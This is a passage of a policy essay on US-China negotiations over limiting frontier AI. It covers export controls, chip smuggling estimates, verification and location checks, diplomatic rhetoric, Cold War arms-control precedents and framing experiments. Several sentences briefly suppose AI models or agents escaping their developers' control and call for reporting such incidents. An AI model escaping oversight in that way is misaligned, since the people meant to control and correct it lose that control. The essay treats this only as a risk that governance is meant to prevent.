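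Opponents also say the controls push China to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors cannot see into. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). China had been spending heavily on chips since 2014, so it would have built some of this industry without the controls. But ServerNews reported that Beijing stepped up its pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips after Washington banned a weaker Nvidia chip in 2025, and kept it up when Washington relented.

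Smuggling weakens the claim that controls keep chips trackable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the evidence comes from comparing China's customs records with Malaysia's, which Beijing does not control. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

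A licensed chip has a named buyer, but the owner of a smuggled chip would have to confess to a crime or expose a supplier to declare it. An agreement under which China registered its chips would therefore need an amnesty for smuggled ones, and it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept that.

I don't think Huawei's small share of world output settles the matter either way. China is far behind in relative compute, which is what matters in a race, but verification depends on the absolute amount. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents a year would fill eight sites of 100,000, each able in theory to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. DeepSeek alone plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, which it intends to use for running models but which could, on paper, complete such a training run in about five weeks. The export controls have kept China weak enough to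 have reasons to bargain, but they have already failed to keep its compute within a supply chain that outsiders can monitor.

### When joining would serve Beijing

The current export controls do not reward China for agreeing to anything. The ozone treaty, by contrast, penalized countries for staying out and lifted the penalties once they joined. The BIS (2026) announcement of the November rule describes it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and lists nothing Beijing could do to have it lifted. If Washington wants to use the controls as leverage, it has to say which ones it would lift and what China would have to do in return.

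An agreement also has to offer something Beijing values. More H200s will not be enough, judging by the stockpile in Hong Kong. China would value memory and chipmaking machines much more, but they would let it build a permanent supply of its own, which Washington could not take back if China cheated. Chips are safer to give because they go out of date and a supplier can stop sending them, which is also why China distrusts them. A mixed offer might work, with rented computing power and some memory released each year that China's compliance is verified, much as the ozone fund paid for factory closures in instalments.

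Instalments also help to keep a member in the agreement. If Washington handed everything over on signature, China would have no future supply to lose by cheating. Suppose instead that each year's supply is worth 10 points to China, the agreement has eight years left, and a secret training programme would be worth 20 points. If detection ends the supply, cheating risks 80 points, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below 25%. With two years left, cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain, so the members should renew the agreement well before it runs out.

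The limit would have to leave the two countries equal. China could therefore accept a common ceiling on training runs more easily than a freeze on each country's share of compute, though the United States would give up more of its lead under a ceiling. The same concern for equality led China to accept the chemical weapons ban and refuse nuclear limits. China would also need to be able to check American laboratories, including the models they keep in-house. Otherwise, its leaders would be trusting a government that has changed its chip rules three times in two years.

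Timing may matter most. If Beijing expects to be stronger in 2031, it can build up before accepting limits, as it did with nuclear warheads. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will still be years behind in 2030 suggests that Beijing would gain little by waiting, though Chinese leaders may believe Huawei's own road map instead. They would have a stronger reason to agree sooner if they came to think that a Chinese model might escape its developer's control in the meantime. So far, Beijing has addressed loss of control only in frameworks and speeches. The first sign of a change would probably be a domestic rule requiring companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities, including models they have not released.

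## Whether hostile or conciliatory framing changes what can be agreed

An offer to limit AI can look like a concession or a trap, depending on who makes it and what they have said before. American officials often describe AI as a race to win, and Chinese officials describe American restrictions as containment. If this language makes each government expect the worst of the other, it could block limits that both would otherwise accept. But governments can make statements without acting on them, so Chinese leaders may care more about American chip policy than about how American officials describe China.

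### Two theories of threats

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two theories that lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, which rests on the security dilemma, both governments mainly want to be safe. A threat frightens the other side into arming, which then seems to confirm the fear behind the threat. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for signs of weakness, so pressure gets it to negotiate, while conciliatory language teaches it that it can gain by delaying.

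The same threat can restrain an ambitious rival and provoke a frightened one, so the choice between the theories depends on what the rival wants, which governments often don't know. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis added that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell whether a state is preparing for one or the other. AI seems to meet at least the second condition, because a data centre used to design drugs looks the same on a satellite image as one used to search for flaws in a rival's power grid.

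The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the spiral in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a small concession, makes it on schedule, lets the rival check it, and invites a similar step without demanding one. It keeps making concessions for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, but retains enough strength to retaliate. Washington could, for example, publish the location and power supply of its ten largest AI data centres and invite Beijing to do the same. Chinese satellites can probably find those sites already, so this would be a safe first step but wouldn't prove much.

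The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a gesture reassures a rival only if a government planning to exploit the rival's trust would be unwilling to make it.

In the earlier game between two governments, a gesture that requires a large sacrifice is not enough to prove that a government is honest. Both governments score 2 if both are lax. An honest government that wins its rival's trust scores 3, a gain of 1, because both become strict. A cheat that wins trust scores 4, a gain of 2, because only its rival becomes strict. If the gesture takes the same number of points from either kind of government, a cheat will find it worth making whenever an honest government would.

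The gesture therefore has to hurt a cheat more than an honest government. Suppose a government that admits inspectors loses 0.5 in secrets, and that a cheat gains 2 if it escapes detection and nothing if it is caught. With a chance *d* of being caught, the cheat expects 2(1 − *d*) − 0.5, which is negative once *d* is above 75%. An honest government still gains 0.5 overall. So an offer to admit inspectors is reassuring only if they are likely to catch cheating, and better monitoring technology would make such offers more convincing as well as making cheating harder.

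The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 gives supporters of the deterrence view a good example of what can go wrong without inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared during the talks. This broke no treaty, and President Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume. Still, President Kennedy said the following March that the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". An AI pause that relied on goodwill would be open to the same objection.

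### The exchange of September 2026

Amodei's essay proposing a slowdown called for both cooperation with China and more pressure on it. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide would "require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", the Los Angeles Times reported. He wanted Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

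Global Times replied the next day, 13 September, with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU. de usar un “manual de Guerra* (2026) summarises the editorial's main charge, that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese AI first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. Global Times called this a hidden agenda, but Amodei had said openly that he wanted a larger lead and restrictions on chips. Apart from the word "strangle", the charge is a fair summary of his plan. Softer wording would probably not have removed the objection, because Global Times objected to the plan itself.

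The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). The state newspaper thus treated loss of control as a danger even while attacking the essay.

Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers, whom Stan quotes. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who supports practical cooperation on safety, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Amodei needs such language to persuade Americans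 to slow down, but it also gives Chinese readers a reason to treat his essay as more than one businessman's opinion.

On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the essay. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI and that all parties should work together, and he announced no retaliation.

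The commerce ministry's remark in Global Times about American "technological hegemony" was most likely reused from a statement it made on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing such hegemony, but the earlier statement, which Sinocism translated as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI* (2026), used almost the same words. It was a response to three American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" and advised American companies how to stop them.

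In the same statement, the ministry called distillation a normal practice and replied that American companies distil Chinese models too. It offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, and threatened countermeasures only if Washington acted against Chinese companies, not in response to the accusation itself. Beijing's harsher official statement was also a response to American government agencies, not to Amodei.

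Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it. She asked what safety cooperation could look like while Washington restricts China's access to chips. The two governments can still warn each other of incidents or compare ways of testing models, since neither requires trading chips. A limit on training is harder to agree on because China would be accepting it while the United States controlled part of its chip supply.

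The Cold War shows that rivals can reach agreements even while one side restricts exports to the other. For more than four decades, Western governments jointly restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. During that time, the United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties limiting nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union already made those weapons in large numbers, so the export restrictions did not determine how strong it would be under the treaties. American chip controls, however, might determine how strong China would be under a limit on AI.

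### One dialogue, two names

Eleven days after Guo's reply, the White House announced the dialogue and incident channel with China, so hostile words from a company chief and a state newspaper did not stop the two governments from reaching a modest agreement. The episode shows little more than that, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and sources had told Reuters that officials planned to discuss frontier risks in mid-September. Trump had also rejected Amodei's call to slow down, so Beijing had no reason to treat the essay as an American offer.

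The sequence of events also doesn't show which theory is right. Someone who believes in deterrence can argue that American pressure led China to negotiate, while someone who believes in the spiral can argue that mutual suspicion is why the agreement contained so little. Choosing between them would require knowing what the governments would have agreed after a friendlier month.

The United States and China did not agree on what to call the technology. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and that Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. Asked about this on 26 September, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Two days later Guo spoke of the "artificial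 intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The governments also described the dialogue's purpose differently at home, so each could tell its own public that it had conceded nothing. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and said the UN should have a central role in governing the technology. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

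That flexibility was probably useful because nothing depends on the name, but it would be dangerous in the definition of an incident. According to The Express Tribune, Bessent said future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. If Washington thought an escaped agent had to be reported and Beijing did not, American officials might take China's silence as a sign that nothing had happened.

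### Warm words and a new chip rule

By November the leaders' language had become much friendlier. The Straits Times reported that in Shenzhen they held hands and hugged briefly, and that Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Bessent had been more guarded before the trip, saying the countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI even as they sought cooperation, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

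On 16 November, Trump told reporters that he didn't think you wanted to "insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip*, but his Commerce Department released its rule against renting chips abroad the same day. Trump also suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He meant this to be friendly, but a Chinese official might hear it as a promise to keep China two or three years behind.

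Beijing also distinguished words from deeds. Xi said the two sides should manage differences they could not yet resolve, and China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. The commerce ministry had meanwhile threatened countermeasures. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said Washington had to take concrete steps to undo the damage.

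The September and November meetings allow a rough comparison. The public argument before the September summit was bitter, yet the two governments agreed in writing to establish an incident channel. In November the leaders were warm, but Washington had just tightened its chip controls, and the two sides reportedly agreed only to explore a notification mechanism. This pattern is consistent with actions affecting agreement more than tone does. But two meetings are very thin evidence, and the November talks may have produced less simply because officials had reached the difficult details.

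### Location checks and the H20

A 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip is a better test for monitoring, because it concerned one of the tools that might be used to verify a limit. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The US government blocked its sale in April and reversed the decision in July.

Meanwhile, members of Congress had proposed ways to stop Nvidia's stronger chips from reaching China. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to confirm their location. Representative Bill Foster wanted rules that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. On 23 July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks.

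On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for someone else to access or control it. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied having one, and its chief security officer argued that building in a "kill switch" would help hackers.

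A location check might tell an inspector that a chip is somewhere near Shanghai, while a kill switch could stop a Chinese data centre from working. The Chinese regulator demanded answers about both together, which made the location check look as threatening as the kill switch. But Foster had linked the two first, and a Chinese official could reasonably worry that a chip able to report its location would later receive a shutdown command. In August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, which must have added to the suspicion.

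Some evidence suggests that insulting language also mattered. Soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20.

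This is the clearest case in the dispute of words apparently affecting a decision about chips. However, the report relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing had other reasons to favour Chinese suppliers. It was still holding back H200s in November 2026, long after Lutnick's remark. The remark may have brought forward a policy that Beijing was inclined to adopt anyway.

The location checks in Cotton's bill would cover advanced chips exported to any country, but not chips used in the United States. Checks under an international agreement could work differently.

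| | American proposals of 2025 | A reciprocal check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips covered | Advanced American chips sent abroad | Chips at large sites in both countries |
| Purpose | To enforce American export controls | To enforce a limit on both countries |
| Who would learn the location | The exporter, with suspected diversion reported to the Commerce Department | Both governments |
| Who could examine the device | Left largely to the United States and the manufacturer | Engineers from both countries |

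Reciprocal checks would remove the complaint that only one side is under surveillance, and China accepts international inspectors at its chemical plants on equal terms. But China would still fear a backdoor, because most of the best chips would be American designs. The United States has a similar fear of Chinese equipment and has kept Huawei out of its telephone networks. It would be unlikely to allow a Chinese-made device in a Texas data centre, even if China made the request in conciliatory terms.

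China would therefore probably have responded to a reciprocal system with less hostility, but not with immediate acceptance. Such a system would have a better chance if the measuring equipment sat outside the chip, where each side could examine it and neither could use it to switch anything off. Beijing might still refuse if its real aim were to make companies buy from Huawei. Washington could test this without committing much by offering to put the same location checks on a few thousand chips in American data centres and report the results to China. No such offer is publicly known.

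### Kennedy and the test ban

Kennedy gave the best-known conciliatory speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and reminded them that "we all breathe the same air". He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

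Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western radio broadcasts. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up their hotline. Negotiators from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow on 15 July, agreed on a partial test ban in ten days, and signed it on 5 August. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the episode as a test of ideas like Osgood's and argued that the approach had largely worked.

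Kennedy's speech was not the only reason the two sides reached agreement. Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before Kennedy gave it, and the missile crisis had badly frightened both leaders. Kennedy also pledged not to test in the atmosphere, and Moscow could check that he kept his word because atmospheric tests release radioactive particles that other countries can detect. With the broken moratorium of 1961 in mind, he said the pledge would end if the other side tested, which the United States could detect in the same way.

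Better relations did not solve the problem of inspections either. To verify a ban on underground tests, the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered two or three. They settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests, and both kept testing underground for more than 25 years. If AI followed the same pattern, a friendlier tone might help Washington and Beijing agree to limit what each can already observe in the other country, such as very large data centres. It would help less with smaller sites that an inspector would have to visit.

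China refused to join the partial test ban, called it a fraud, and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. The ban reassured Moscow, but Beijing saw it as an attempt by two nuclear powers to stop other countries from joining them. India or France could see a conciliatory agreement on AI between the United States and China in much the same way.

### Reagan and the missiles in Europe

Ronald Reagan is the usual example of a leader who can still reach an agreement after using hostile rhetoric. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and in December 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with its leader. The treaty eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

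But the years of harshest language did not produce the treaty. In November 1983 the United States began to deploy new missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Reagan softened his tone in a January 1984 speech, in which he imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple meeting and finding how much they had in common. New nuclear talks began in March 1985, just as Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Gorbachev later dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles include limits on American missile defence, which cleared the way for the treaty.

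Supporters of pressure can still make a strong case from these events, based more on the missiles than on the speeches. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy them but also offered to negotiate limits, and in 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviets therefore knew what they would gain by agreeing. The United States has made no comparable statement to Chinese leaders about what would end its chip controls.

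Kydd puts more weight on Soviet actions. Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington, admitted American inspectors, withdrew from Afghanistan and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. An expansionist Soviet leader would have been very unlikely to do all this, so Western governments had good reason to change their minds. Under the treaty, inspectors also permanently monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country, which gave both governments more confidence than any choice of words could have.

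The INF negotiations don't fully fit either theory. American pressure gave the Soviet Union something to bargain over, but most of the progress came after both sides had become less hostile and the Soviets had a new leader. Reagan's earlier language didn't prevent a deal. When a reporter in Moscow asked him in 1988 about having called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he said he had been talking about another time.

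In 1949 President Truman's National Security Council drafted NSC/41, a paper on the effect of economic pressure on China, which Gray describes in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. NSC/41 recommended controls on a small group of security-related goods and argued against severe restrictions. It predicted that allies would not go along and that maximum pressure would strengthen support for the Chinese government, push China towards the Soviet Union and leave little room for negotiation.

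Washington went on to restrict trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. China stayed close to Moscow through most of the 1950s, as the drafters had feared, but the fighting between American and Chinese soldiers in Korea was surely a bigger reason than the trade restrictions. The paper's more lasting lesson is that restrictions can become useful concessions if a government is willing to lift them. The existing trade embargo gave President Nixon something to ease in 1971, before his visit to Beijing.

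### What experiments have found

Historical cases always involve more than language. Experiments can isolate the effect of language by giving similar groups different messages, though the participants are usually members of the public, not negotiators.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most relevant experiment for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), as part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that experts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups also read a short article. The first article urged the United States to stay ahead, the second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third gave the same warning with an appeal to common humanity. Everyone then rated two statements, one supporting more military AI and the other supporting cooperation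 with China even at the expense of some American advantages.

The messages made little difference. Only one of the six effects tested (three messages on two opinions) was statistically significant. People who read the plain warning about war were less likely to support more spending on military AI. None of the messages significantly changed support for cooperation. The one significant result could be a false positive, because six independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one, even if no message had any effect.

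On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other. This suggests that many Americans do not see competition and cooperation as opposites. Bessent similarly talks about both winning and sharing test methods. But the survey is more than eight years old, so its respondents had never used a modern chatbot or heard of AI agents breaking into companies.

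In *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments on the public in China and the United States and found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both countries. They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the other country's point of view. It helped less than many scholars had assumed and could backfire when people felt that the other side threatened their country's identity or goals. An American who imagines how Beijing sees chip controls may conclude that Beijing has good reason to cheat.

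Tough language may also help a leader win domestic support for an agreement. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks used survey experiments to test the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Americans were more confident in a reconciliation with an enemy when a hawkish president pursued it than when a dovish one did. Trump may therefore find it easier to defend an agreement with Xi than a more conciliatory president would. But Chinese officials also hear the speeches he gives to reassure Americans, and may take them at face value.

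No known published experiment has tested whether framing changes support for compute monitoring. A useful one would describe the same inspections to people in both countries, sometimes as a way to stop a rival and sometimes as a way to prevent accidents. It would separately vary whether inspectors visited one country or both. If reciprocity raised support more than the description did, negotiators would have a reason to seek equal terms before working on tone. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with officials and engineers, who would have more say than the public over whether inspectors could enter a data centre.
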